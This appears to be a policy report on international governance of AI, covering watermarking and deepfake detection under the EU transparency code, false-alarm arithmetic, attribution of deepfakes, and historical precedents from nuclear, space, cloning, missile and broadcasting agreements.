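Some of those websites do not exist yet. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies with large AI services and found no dedicated public detector at seven of them. Only one of the other six companies' detectors identified every image from its own company's generator.

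### The EU code on marking AI content

The most detailed official rules for these tools are in the European Union's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but the AI Act's marking duties are compulsory either way. Since 2 December, those duties have also applied to AI systems that were on the market before August.

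Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, start from the judgement that no single technique is good enough for content that people can share online. Companies that sign the section for AI providers accept these main technical duties:

- **Two layers of marks.** Images, audio and video must carry both digitally signed metadata and an invisible or inaudible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and very short text is exempt.
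- **A free detector.** Each company must let people check whether its system made a file. Small providers may charge very heavy users, but the media, fact-checkers, police and researchers always get free access.
- **Resistance to editing.** The marks and detector together should withstand compression, screenshots, cropping and even filming a screen, as far as this is technically feasible. Companies must also test them against deliberate removal and forgery.
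- **Shared checking.** By 2 February 2027, companies must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a public signpost in the file that shows which detector to use.

IPTC considers C2PA the only existing technology that meets the requirement for signed metadata. C2PA can be combined with a watermark that carries a reference number. If a platform strips the provenance record, a checker can use the number to retrieve a stored copy.

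However, the code sets no maximum error rate. Until regulators recognise common benchmarks, companies test their marks against internal ones, so two companies could report success after running quite different tests. The code also only "encourages" signatories that run social networks to preserve metadata, even though Indicator's audits found that platforms were among the weakest parts of the system. Developers of open-source models only have to advise users not to remove the marks.

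By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for AI providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to the European Commission (2026). Midjourney, TikTok's owner ByteDance and the company behind Grok are not on the list. Massin, who heads Google's government affairs work in Brussels, also warned that too many overlapping labels could confuse the people they are meant to help. Google would save money with fewer rules, but the concern is reasonable, since viewers would learn to ignore labels if every lightly edited photograph carried one.

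A free public detector also creates a security problem, because a forger can alter a picture slightly, test it, and repeat until the detector no longer finds the mark. Young and colleagues recommend safeguards, such as using several watermarks, before companies open their watermark detectors to the public. The code suggests limiting how often one person can use a detector. An international text that provides for public detectors should allow both measures.

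### Detectors trained to spot fakes

Detectors could in principle catch unmarked fakes. Developers train them on many real and fake examples until they pick up statistical traces that AI generators leave. But every generator leaves different traces, so a detector may do well on the kinds of fakes it was trained on and badly on new ones.

The detector in *UniGADD* (November 2026) did relatively well on images from generators it had not been trained on. The researchers withheld between 3 and 13 image generators from its training, using ten random selections for each number. It was right on 92% of images from generators it had trained on and 84% of images from those it had not. As the number of withheld generators rose from 3 to 13, its accuracy on unfamiliar ones fell by 15 percentage points, compared with 31 points for an older method.

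Other detectors lose more performance on videos from unfamiliar collections. In *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026), researchers trained detectors on a standard collection of manipulated face videos. They scored about 0.96, where 1 is perfect, on videos from the same collection, but only 0.64 to 0.84 on other collections.

Tests on fakes that people have actually shared give a more realistic picture of how well detectors work. One such collection, Deepfake-Eval-2024, contains deepfakes that circulated on social media during 2024. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that the first three open-source detectors fine-tuned for this collection were right 61% to 69% of the time, and the best commercial product 82%. The paper's better-tuned version of an old, simple method reached 81%. *Continuously Evolving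 Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial system reached 90%.

Some researchers are more optimistic. Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, adjusted 0.03% of an existing image model's parameters and got good results across 14 datasets from 2019 to 2025. They also found that newer academic datasets were not consistently harder than older ones. These results are encouraging, but academic datasets do not fully reproduce the threat from a forger who can test a video against public detectors before releasing it.

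Small AI edits to real photographs are especially hard to detect. In a comparison of detectors, The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reported that most classified as real an altered image of a woman arrested in Minneapolis, which the White House had posted. The detectors also missed most of the alterations in the newspaper's own tests.

Bontcheva and colleagues concluded that detectors of this kind were not mature enough to meet the AI Act's quality requirements, so the code leaves them optional. Companies are still trying to improve them. In summer 2026 Nvidia introduced one for newsrooms that analyses video from many generators and does not need a watermark. EBU Spotlight got mixed results when it tried the demo version.

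### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms if fakes were rare. Suppose that a platform checks 10,000 videos, of which 100 are fake. The detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real videos:

- fakes correctly flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- real videos wrongly flagged: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495
- total alarms: 95 + 495 = 590
- share of alarms that are right: 95 ÷ 590 ≈ 16%

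About five out of six videos that the detector flags would therefore be real. It is more useful for clearing videos, because only 5 of the 9,410 it passes would be fake.

A single accuracy figure hides this. In this example, a program that called every video real would be right 99% of the time while detecting no deepfakes. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of image detectors, therefore recommends reporting the error rates for real and fake content separately.

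The share of correct alarms depends on how common fakes are and on how often the detector flags real videos. The table assumes throughout that it catches 95% of fakes:

| Fakes among the videos checked | Alarms that are right, if 5% of real videos set one off | If 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 91% |
| 10% | 68% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |

An international body should therefore check only recordings that a government or news organisation has good reason to question, rather than scan everything on social media. A far larger share of those recordings would be fake, so the results would be much more reliable. The body could also run a second detector on the videos flagged by the first. If the two made their mistakes independently, 78% of the videos that both flagged in the original example would be fake. In practice, detectors trained on similar material probably make many of the same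 mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

### Is it synthetic, who made it, and did a state order it?

A body investigating complaints about deepfakes would have to answer these questions separately, because each needs different evidence. Gowal and colleagues note that even a perfect detector of AI images would usually not identify an image's exact origin.

A watermark or valid provenance record from an AI company is strong evidence that the company's tool made or altered a file. A score from deepfake-detection software is much weaker evidence and should only be a reason to look further. Investigators can also search for the original footage, compare the scene with other recordings and ask the people shown.

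A mark can identify the AI service that made a deepfake, but to trace the user, the service still has to connect the file to a customer. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) describes how companies could keep records that link each output to a user's account. The method raises privacy concerns, requires cooperation across borders, and fails when the maker runs an open-source tool on a private computer. The EU code lets companies log outputs but does not require it, so an investigator may find no records.

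The fake Biden call in New Hampshire is a well-documented example of how investigators can trace a recording to a person. Pindrop, an audio security company, analysed the recording and concluded that the voice probably came from ElevenLabs' software. Separately, state officials and a telephone industry group traced the calls through the phone companies to a Texas firm that sent them.

Audio analysis had identified a tool and telephone records had identified a company, but it took a witness to identify the person behind the call. Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, told NBC News that a political consultant, Steve Kramer, had paid him $150 to make the recording. Kramer admitted responsibility. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

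Kramer had also done paid work for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden. Phillips' campaign denied knowing about the call and Kramer said he had acted on his own, but no analysis of the recording could have shown whether those statements were true.

**Did a state order it?** Linking a deepfake to an intelligence service is the same kind of problem as linking one to a campaign. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a private person's act counts as a state's if the person was acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. The proof would have to come from payments, messages or insiders, much as it does for cyber operations. The software's country of origin doesn't show which state, if any, was involved, because a contractor anywhere can download a Chinese open-weight model or rent an American one.

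An international body could often report within days whether a recording was synthetic, but it might need months to find the maker and might never prove a state's role. It should publish these conclusions separately, with a level of confidence for each. Otherwise, strong evidence that a video is fake could lead people to put too much trust in a guess about which government made it.

### When real footage is dismissed as fake

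Once people know that anyone can fake a video, a guilty person can more easily deny a real one. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. It matters for an international declaration because the footage governments most want to deny may be evidence of war crimes.

Genuine material sometimes comes under suspicion. At the start of the war between Israel and Hamas, some observers dismissed a photograph of a charred body as an AI fake. Several experts said it was probably real, but The New York Times reports that the doubts had already spread widely.

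Detectors can add to the confusion by labelling real photographs as AI-generated. In April and May 2026, NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sources, ran 15 authentic photographs from the war between the United States and Iran through five detectors. ScamAI wrongly called six of them AI-generated, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one, while Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes. In total, 10 of the 75 checks (13%) were false alarms. The sample was small and the tools varied widely, but anyone who wanted to discredit a real photograph could have chosen a detector that called it AI-generated. The New York Times, however, found that detectors were generally better with real images than with fake ones.

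Young and colleagues warn of "reversal" attacks, which make authentic media look synthetic or synthetic media look authentic. For example, someone could use an AI tool to change a cloud in a genuine photograph of a massacre. The new copy would carry a valid AI watermark, and a careless viewer might conclude that the whole scene was invented. Young and colleagues suggest showing people which part of a picture has changed, and giving the public only results that deserve high confidence.

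The benefit of making false denials is less certain. The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but the denials were largely ineffective when people had seen video of it. The researchers collected their data before convincing AI video became common, so video may offer less protection against such denials now.

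Signed provenance records are probably the best technical defence, because they let a news agency or human rights investigator show where footage came from and that nobody has changed it since. They do not help with recordings from devices that make no records, and a witness in a dictatorship may need to stay anonymous. A declaration could add a political commitment by governments not to call a recording fake without publishing their technical evidence. Other governments and journalists could easily see whether any evidence had appeared, and independent experts could examine it.

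## How declarations on weapons, space and cloning have fared

Supporters of an AI declaration can point to two General Assembly texts from the early 1960s, on nuclear weapons and on outer space, that were followed by treaties within seven years. Later texts on cloning, satellites and missiles have stayed voluntary. The differences between these cases give some idea of what an AI declaration might lead to, though there are too few to prove much.

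### The Irish resolution and the nuclear treaty

Ireland first raised the issue of the spread of nuclear weapons in the General Assembly in 1958 and proposed a new text in each of the next three years. In 1960 the Assembly asked governments to voluntarily refrain from spreading the weapons until they could negotiate a permanent agreement. According to the UN General Assembly's *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* (1960), 68 states voted in favour, none voted against and 26 abstained.

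The "Irish resolution" that people usually cite is resolution 1665 (XVI) of 4 December 1961, which called for an international agreement. Under it, states with nuclear weapons would promise not to hand over control of them or the information needed to make them, and all other states would promise not to make or acquire them. The first two articles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) follow the same plan.

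*Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Ronan, 1961), a confidential report that an Irish delegate sent to Dublin the next day, describes how Ireland won support from both sides in the Cold War. Ireland showed the draft to the main powers in advance. To satisfy the Soviet Union, it moved the mention of inspection from the resolution's requests to its preamble. It left out a clause that would have sent the subject to a new disarmament committee, and it avoided the question of American nuclear weapons stationed in allied countries. The United States, Britain and ten other states voted in committee against a Swedish resolution that raised that question.

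France still had objections and would have abstained in a vote. Ireland therefore suggested adopting the text by acclamation, meaning the chair declares it approved without a vote. France reluctantly agreed. The adoption appeared unanimous, but France still disagreed: it stayed away from the treaty negotiations and joined the NPT only in 1992.

General Assembly resolution 1665 (XVI) created no way to verify compliance and mentioned inspection only in its preamble. Security Council Report's short summary, *A/RES/1665 (XVI)* (1961), therefore seems to overstate the resolution by describing it as a call for comprehensive safeguards.

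The treaty took more than six further years, during which China tested its first nuclear weapon. The United Nations yearbook for 1967 records that the disarmament committee in Geneva gave the treaty high priority and met for much of the year, but could not finish the draft. On 12 June 1968 the UN General Assembly endorsed the finished treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1968).

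That vote was a poor guide to what governments did next. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against the treaty, but all four eventually joined. Israel and Pakistan voted in favour but never joined, and both acquired nuclear weapons, although Israel has never confirmed having them. South Africa also voted in favour and then built six bombs, which it dismantled before joining in 1991.

The treaty probably owed more to circumstances than to the resolution. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the number of nuclear powers, and both had said so in their 1961 disarmament proposals. According to Ronan, the Irish foreign minister, Frank Aiken, observed that the nuclear powers had so far refused to give their allies control of nuclear weapons, even under pressure. The resolution therefore asked them to promise something they were already doing. The International Atomic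 Energy Agency, founded in 1957, could supply inspectors. NATO had also dropped a plan for a jointly owned nuclear-armed fleet, which the Soviet Union had seen as a way of arming West Germany.

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and nearly all other states belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members still disagree about disarmament. Japan's delegate recalls in a United Nations meeting record that a single state blocked the final document of the 2022 review conference. That state was Russia, one of the treaty's original sponsors.

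### The space declaration and the 1967 treaty

The General Assembly unanimously adopted its declaration on outer space on 13 December 1963. It allows every state to explore space and bars all of them from claiming the Moon or a planet as territory. Two months earlier, the Assembly had separately called on states not to put nuclear weapons into orbit. The Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967, turned both texts into binding law after little more than three years.

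The UN's 1963 declaration on outer space made governments responsible for what private organisations do in space, and required governments to authorise and continually supervise them. This principle later became Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. It is especially relevant to AI because companies build most frontier models. A similar clause in an AI declaration would stop a government from excusing a broken promise by blaming a company.

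Several conditions made this treaty easier to reach than the NPT. In 1963 only the United States and the Soviet Union could put anything into orbit. That August they had signed a treaty with Britain banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. An American nuclear test high above the Pacific in 1962 had damaged several satellites, so each side knew a bomb in space could wreck its own equipment. Cook (2026), in *How China’s space weapons could threaten America*, gives the same reason for the continuing taboo on nuclear weapons in orbit. Ground-based missiles could already reach any target, so the two powers gave up little of military value.

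The treaty has weak provisions for checking compliance. Members may visit one another's stations on the Moon, but they have no right to inspect a satellite in orbit. Other governments can track a launch, but they may not know exactly what the rocket carries.

The treaty also lets countries place other weapons in orbit, because it bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction there. In September 2026 the United States acknowledged that it was operating weapons in orbit (CNA, *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race*, 2026). China tested one in late October, and *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it may have been part of a system for hitting satellites with a missile or projectile. The Pentagon confirmed that it knew of the test, and President Trump said the United States was testing weapons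 in space too (Trevithick and Altman, *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*, 2026).

Based on what is publicly known, neither country has broken the treaty. Experts interviewed by PBS News think it needs updating (*Some nations have deployed space weapons. Here's what issues are worrying experts*, 2026). If an AI declaration covered only help with biological weapons, states could likewise keep their promise while competing in everything it left out.

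### The cloning declaration

The talks on human cloning began with plans for a treaty and ended with a declaration. In December 2001 the General Assembly set up a committee to consider a convention against reproductive cloning, which produces a cloned baby. Almost every government wanted to ban reproductive cloning, but they disagreed about therapeutic cloning, in which scientists clone embryos to obtain cells for medical research.

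The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* records how the talks broke down. By 2003 there were two rival drafts. Costa Rica, the United States and 43 other states sponsored one against all human cloning. Belgium, China, Japan, Britain and ten others sponsored the other, which would have let each country decide about cloning for research. In November, Iran moved on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference to postpone the debate for two years. The Assembly's legal committee agreed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly shortened the delay to one year, but in 2004 the committee settled for a declaration.

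The UN General Assembly adopted its declaration on human cloning on 8 March 2005. It asks states to ban all kinds of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. South Africa's delegate said the language was deliberately ambiguous. Governments that opposed embryo research could read it as a total ban, while those that supported the research could argue that such work protects human life.

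The UN General Assembly adopted the cloning declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions (United Nations, 2005). Another 36 states were absent, so only 44% of the 191 members voted in favour. Seven of the absent delegations later told UN staff that they had meant to vote yes, which would have raised the total to 91, still less than half of the membership.

Nobody checks whether states follow the cloning declaration, and several opponents immediately said it would not change their policies. Britain said it would continue its strong support for stem cell research, and China, India and South Korea said they would keep their own approach to therapeutic cloning. The United States voted in favour but has not passed a federal ban on human cloning, and in 2013 scientists in Oregon derived stem cells from cloned human embryos.

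There is no confirmed case of a cloned baby, but the declaration contributed little to this. Many countries had already banned reproductive cloning, and the technique is unreliable and dangerous.

The campaign for a total ban thus prevented a treaty against reproductive cloning, which nearly everyone agreed to prohibit. France said it was convinced there was clear agreement on prohibiting reproductive cloning, and Singapore complained that the original initiative had been "hijacked". Negotiations on deepfakes carry much the same risk, because governments largely agree about sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented, but disagree about political falsehood.

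### The resolution on anti-satellite tests

The campaign against tests that destroy satellites had a much narrower aim. On 15 November 2021 Russia fired a missile from the ground at one of its own old satellites. The collision left at least 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests with "direct-ascent" missiles, which fly straight from the ground to their target.

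That December, the UN General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022) called on all states to make the same promise and to keep discussing further steps. The resolution does not provide for inspections or reports, but these are hardly necessary because several governments and companies track debris and would soon notice a destructive test.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution against destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions and 20 states not voting, according to its voting record. China and Russia voted against it and India abstained, SpaceNews reported. By October 2023, 37 states had promised not to conduct such tests. However, the Secure World Foundation's *Direct Ascent Antisatellite Missile Tests* notes that only four states had ever shown that they could destroy a satellite this way: the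 United States, Russia, China and India. Of those four, only the United States had made the promise, so the other 36 states that made it had never conducted such a test.

SpacePolicyOnline's *UK and South Korea Join Pledge Against Destructive ASAT Tests* calls the American promise not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests very narrow. The United States can still build the missiles and test them against an empty point in space. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* points out that the promise is also easy to withdraw because Congress has never made it law.

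No state is publicly known to have destroyed a satellite with a missile since the Russian test. This is encouraging, but such events were already rare. There were four from 2007 to 2021, one by each of the four states, or about 0.27 a year. If they happened at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in the next five years would be:

e^(−0.27 × 5) ≈ 0.26

A gap this long would therefore occur about one time in four even if the resolution had no effect. States also have selfish reasons to stop testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) argues that a ban on debris-making tests suits every country active in space. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) counts 6,904 tracked pieces of debris from past weapons tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit.

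According to the same report, 13 countries are developing ways to attack or disrupt satellites, including jamming, lasers and cyberattacks. In current wars, armed forces have used only methods that do not destroy the satellite. The resolution may therefore have strengthened a limit on one method that creates debris, but it has not slowed the competition in space weapons.

### Missile exports and launch notices

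The Missile Technology Control Regime is probably the closest precedent for a voluntary agreement on exporting AI chips or model weights. The G7 countries set it up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and it now has 35 members, including Russia. The members share export guidelines and a list of missiles and parts, which each country applies through its own law.

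The guidelines are strictest for rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, which members should almost never sell. Members tell one another when they refuse an export, so that a buyer cannot simply try another supplier, but they do not inspect one another.

The Missile Technology Control Regime has had some success. In the early 1990s, pressure from members helped to end the Condor II missile, a project involving Argentina, Egypt and Iraq. But North Korea, which never joined, sold missiles and missile technology to Iran, Pakistan and others. China is not a member either, although it has promised to follow some of the rules. Members can also reinterpret the guidelines when they hurt exports. In 2020 the United States decided to apply the looser rules to large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, which made them easier to sell.

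The Missile Technology Control Regime has no treaty and no inspectorate, so a similar arrangement for AI would suit Washington's dislike of new institutions. Its threshold has also stayed relevant, because a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres is as useful to an attacker now as it was in 1987. But a compute threshold for AI would need frequent revision, and export officers cannot stop copies of model weights at a border.

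The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, launched in 2002, is less demanding and has many more participants. More than 140 states subscribe to it. They promise to show restraint in developing missiles, to report on their missile and space programmes each year, and to give notice before launching a ballistic missile or space rocket. They may keep and test any missiles. China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan have not subscribed.

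Governments with radar and early-warning satellites can compare the launch notices given under the Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles with actual launches. The Code's annual reports are harder to check, and many subscribers fail to submit them. Notices of large AI training runs would serve a similar purpose to the launch notices, but outsiders cannot see a training run begin.

### A binding ban without inspections

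The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a treaty does not by itself solve the problem of verification. It opened for signature in April 1972 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it gives members no right to carry out inspections. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state or an ally may have a veto.

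The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, joined it, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments had no right to investigate at the site. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

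Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later tried to add inspections, but in 2001, after six years of negotiations, the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspections would put companies' secrets at risk without catching determined cheats. The objection had some force, because a factory can use the same equipment to make vaccines or weapons, and can clean it before inspectors arrive. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. A government that opposes global AI governance may therefore accept verification aimed at a particular weapon.

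The convention has had some value. Nearly every state has joined, and no government now openly defends keeping biological weapons. But the United States had renounced its own in 1969, before the treaty existed, and the treaty did not protect the countries that complied from the one that violated it.

### Declarations on military AI

Voluntary declarations on military AI already exist. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 at the first REAIM summit, a conference in The Hague on responsible military AI.

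Few governments endorsed the declaration at first. Palayer and Bruun (2025) recount in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the United States revised it that November and dropped a passage about AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. Some states had feared that endorsing the passage would make nuclear weapons look legitimate. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed the new version, which contains ten principles. The endorsing states formed working groups on testing, accountability and oversight, but nobody checks whether their armed forces follow the principles.

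The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that 63 states adopted. China, India and Israel attended but did not join, and the hosts had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. One sentence in the Blueprint stresses the need to prevent AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The Netherlands and South Korea put many of the same ideas into a General Assembly resolution but left that point out. The full Assembly adopted the resolution by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions.

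Support from the leading military powers has since weakened. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a follow-up resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). It received eight more votes in favour than the 2024 resolution, but the United States and Israel, which had not opposed the earlier text, voted against it. The United States also turned against the yearly resolution on autonomous weapons, which it had supported in 2024. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration is among the likely reasons.

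The third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, won less support than the second. Only 35 of the 85 countries there endorsed its outcome, and neither the United States nor China did. A more modest UN process continues alongside the summits. The 2025 resolution scheduled three days of informal talks in Geneva for June 2026 but did not ask states to limit any use of AI.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can pick and attack targets without a human decision, for more than ten years and still disagree on how to describe them. In 2025, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description. Most others wanted to delete it, partly because it might exempt a weapon that only injured people or damaged property. Guterres had asked for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but the expert group's task for 2024 to 2026 was only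 to draft elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding.

### The cases compared

The table compares the cases on four points that could affect whether states keep a promise or turn it into a treaty. The last two rows apply the same points to AI non-proliferation and deepfakes.

| Subject | Can outsiders see a breach? | Useful in civilian life? | Who had it at the time? | Did the leading powers want restraint? |
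|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1961–68 | Tests, yes; secret work, only in part | Yes, but power stations need no bomb-grade material | Four states, then five | The two superpowers did |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1963–67 | Launches, yes; their cargo, hardly | Rockets, yes; orbiting bombs, no | Two states | Yes |
| Human cloning, 2005 | Laboratory work, no | Yes, in medical research | Many laboratories | On babies, yes; on research, no |
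| Destructive anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Yes, from the debris | No | Four states | Only the United States |
| Missiles, since 1987 | Flights, yes; sales of parts, often not | Yes, as space rockets | A growing number of states | Western powers and later Russia; China in part |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Rarely | The equipment, yes | A few states, with many more able to start | The Soviet Union only claimed to |
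| Military AI, since 2023 | Rarely | Yes | Many armed forces | Divided, and less than before |
| **Dangerous AI capabilities** | Published weights, yes; theft and private training, mostly not | Very | A few developers, then many people within months | Not jointly |
| **Deepfakes** | The fake, often; its maker, often not | Very | Anyone with a computer | On sexual images, largely |

AI non-proliferation resembles the nuclear case of 1961 in that a few organisations, mostly in two rival countries, lead the field. But the leading AI developers are companies, anyone can copy their products, and the two governments have not both decided that they want fewer holders. In civilian use and visibility, AI is much closer to biology, where a binding ban did not stop a major power from cheating.

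A promise not to publish dangerous model weights is more like the promise on anti-satellite tests, because outsiders can see a breach. The resolution on those tests passed easily, but China and Russia opposed it and remained free to test. A promise on weights could have the same weakness if states with no frontier developers signed it and China, where companies publish most of the capable open-weight models, did not.

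Deepfakes have most in common with cloning, since many people have the tools and governments agree on only some of the abuses. The main difference is that victims of sexual deepfakes can often discover the images and complain, which gives national police and courts cases to pursue.

### How much the comparison can prove

In both cases that led to treaties, the strongest powers already wanted restraint and gave up little by promising it. It is a reasonable guess, though only weakly supported by these cases, that an AI declaration will not lead to a treaty until Washington and Beijing also want restraint.

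The seven past cases in the table are a small and biased sample. People remember the Irish resolution because a famous treaty followed it, and few remember the many General Assembly texts that had no visible effect. Even if each of the four points had a yes or no answer, there would be 16 possible combinations and only seven cases. Several points also changed together. The early space declaration had only two relevant powers, and both wanted restraint, so one cannot tell from it which of these mattered more.

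Judging what the powers wanted is also partly circular, because historians infer it from what those powers later signed. A treaty that followed a declaration may have come from an agreement that was already forming, so the declaration may have been an early sign of that agreement rather than its cause.

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines weakens the pattern, because it came about without the United States, Russia or China, none of which has joined it. More than 160 other states have joined, and many destroyed their stockpiles. The treaty's limits became clearer in 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia, which had never accepted the ban.

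## How agreements on cyber operations and false news have fared

Deepfakes are cheap to make and easy to deny, and a rule against them restricts what people may publish. In these respects, agreements on propaganda, false news and hacking are closer precedents than agreements on missiles or satellites. Richter notes in *Fake News and Freedom of the Media* (2019) that some people regard fake news as an old practice that the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, tackled in the 1930s, while others see a new threat to democracy. The comparison with the 1930s suits deepfakes because radio also gave governments a new way to reach millions of people in other countries directly.

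### The 1936 convention on broadcasting

The *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (League of Nations, 1937) obliges governments to stop certain broadcasts from their territory. Article 3 covers those likely to harm "good international understanding" through statements that those responsible know, or ought to know, are incorrect. If the error is discovered only later, the government must have it corrected as soon as possible. Article 4 requires stations to check news about international relations by all means in their power, especially in a crisis. Governments must ensure that private stations comply too.

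Twenty-eight states signed the treaty, but 13 of them never ratified it. Germany and Japan did not sign. Italy was prominent in the talks but withdrew its delegation shortly before the signing, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936). The United States stayed out because of its constitutional protection of free speech. Critics at the time argued that the states likely to ratify would not have made such broadcasts anyway, according to Baade's *Fake News and International Law* (2018). The treaty took effect in April 1938, 17 months before the Second World War, and played no significant role before or during the war.

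In the 1980s the Soviet Union revived the treaty for its own purposes. It had signed in 1936 but ratified only in 1982, and then called on others to join. It accused Western stations such as Radio Free Europe of subversion and often jammed their signals. Article 1 was probably the most useful part for Moscow, because it prohibits broadcasts that incite people to act against a country's internal order and makes no exception for true statements. East Germany also joined, after concluding that it would not need to change any of its laws. The Soviet Union and its allies refused to let an international court settle disputes without their consent, which made it hard to hold them to account for their own propaganda.

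Baade treats the withdrawal of Australia, France and Britain as a reaction to the Soviet ratification, but the list of members in the United Nations' *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* slightly complicates this account. France said it was leaving because its 1982 broadcasting law did not appear compatible with the treaty. The Netherlands announced its withdrawal nearly three weeks before the UN received the Soviet ratification. Four democracies left between 1982 and 1985, while six states with communist governments joined.

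More than 30 states were still parties to the treaty in 2018, including Russia, Brazil and India, but Baade found that nobody had ever applied it.

The League and later the UN distinguished *false* news, which states something untrue, from *distorted* news, which presents true facts misleadingly. Baade applies this distinction to a case from January 2016, when Lisa, a 13-year-old Russian-German girl, disappeared in Berlin for about 30 hours. Russian state television reported her aunt's claim that foreigners had abducted and raped her, and more than 700 people demonstrated outside the German chancellery. Phone data later showed that she had been at a friend's home. The Russian state-funded outlets RT and Sputnik reported the official denials accurately, but framed the case as a sign that refugees had made German cities unsafe. Baade concludes that their coverage was distorted, not false, and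 would not have violated the 1936 treaty.

Baade thinks governments can sensibly prohibit false news but should tolerate distorted news, because a ban on distortion would be too easy to abuse. A deepfake that shows a minister saying words she never said is false news. A genuine clip with a slanted caption is usually only distorted, so a rule on deepfakes should not cover it, even though it may do as much damage.

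### The right of correction

After the Second World War, the UN tried to let a state harmed by a false report reply to it, instead of stopping the report. The idea resembles the right of reply, which has existed in French press law since 1822 (Youm, 2008). American diplomats supported it at first, and a US representative proposed a right to counteract false news in 1947. The General Assembly approved a broader news convention containing such a right in May 1949 (Dawn's *Freedom of information*). That convention stalled, and in 1952 the Assembly made its correction provisions a separate treaty, hoping they would help to "curb the dissemination of false news" (UN General Assembly's *Convention on the International Right of Correction* (1952)).

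The drafters had already rejected a more ambitious system. In the preamble of the United Nations' *Convention on the International Right of Correction*, they say it is "not at present practicable" to verify reports internationally in a way that could lead to penalties. They settled on this procedure:

1. A member state objects to a news report from abroad as false or distorted, and as capable of harming its foreign relations or its "national prestige or dignity".
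2. It writes a short statement of the facts, without comment or opinion. It sends this to the member states where the report appeared, with the exact text of the report and evidence that it came from abroad. The news agency or correspondent gets a copy.
3. Within five days, each of those governments releases the statement to the journalists and news agencies working in its territory, whatever it thinks of the facts. No newspaper has to print it.
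4. If a government fails to do this, the complaining state may treat that government's own corrections the same way. It may also turn to the UN Secretary-General.
5. The Secretary-General publicises the statement and the original report within ten days, along with any comments from the government that failed to act.

The treaty needed only six members to take effect, but it did not do so until August 1962. In 2018 it had 17 members, or 9% of the UN's membership, and Baade found no case in which a state had used it. With so few members, a correction would reach the press of only a few countries. The treaty is also less useful now because any foreign ministry can publish a denial online within minutes.

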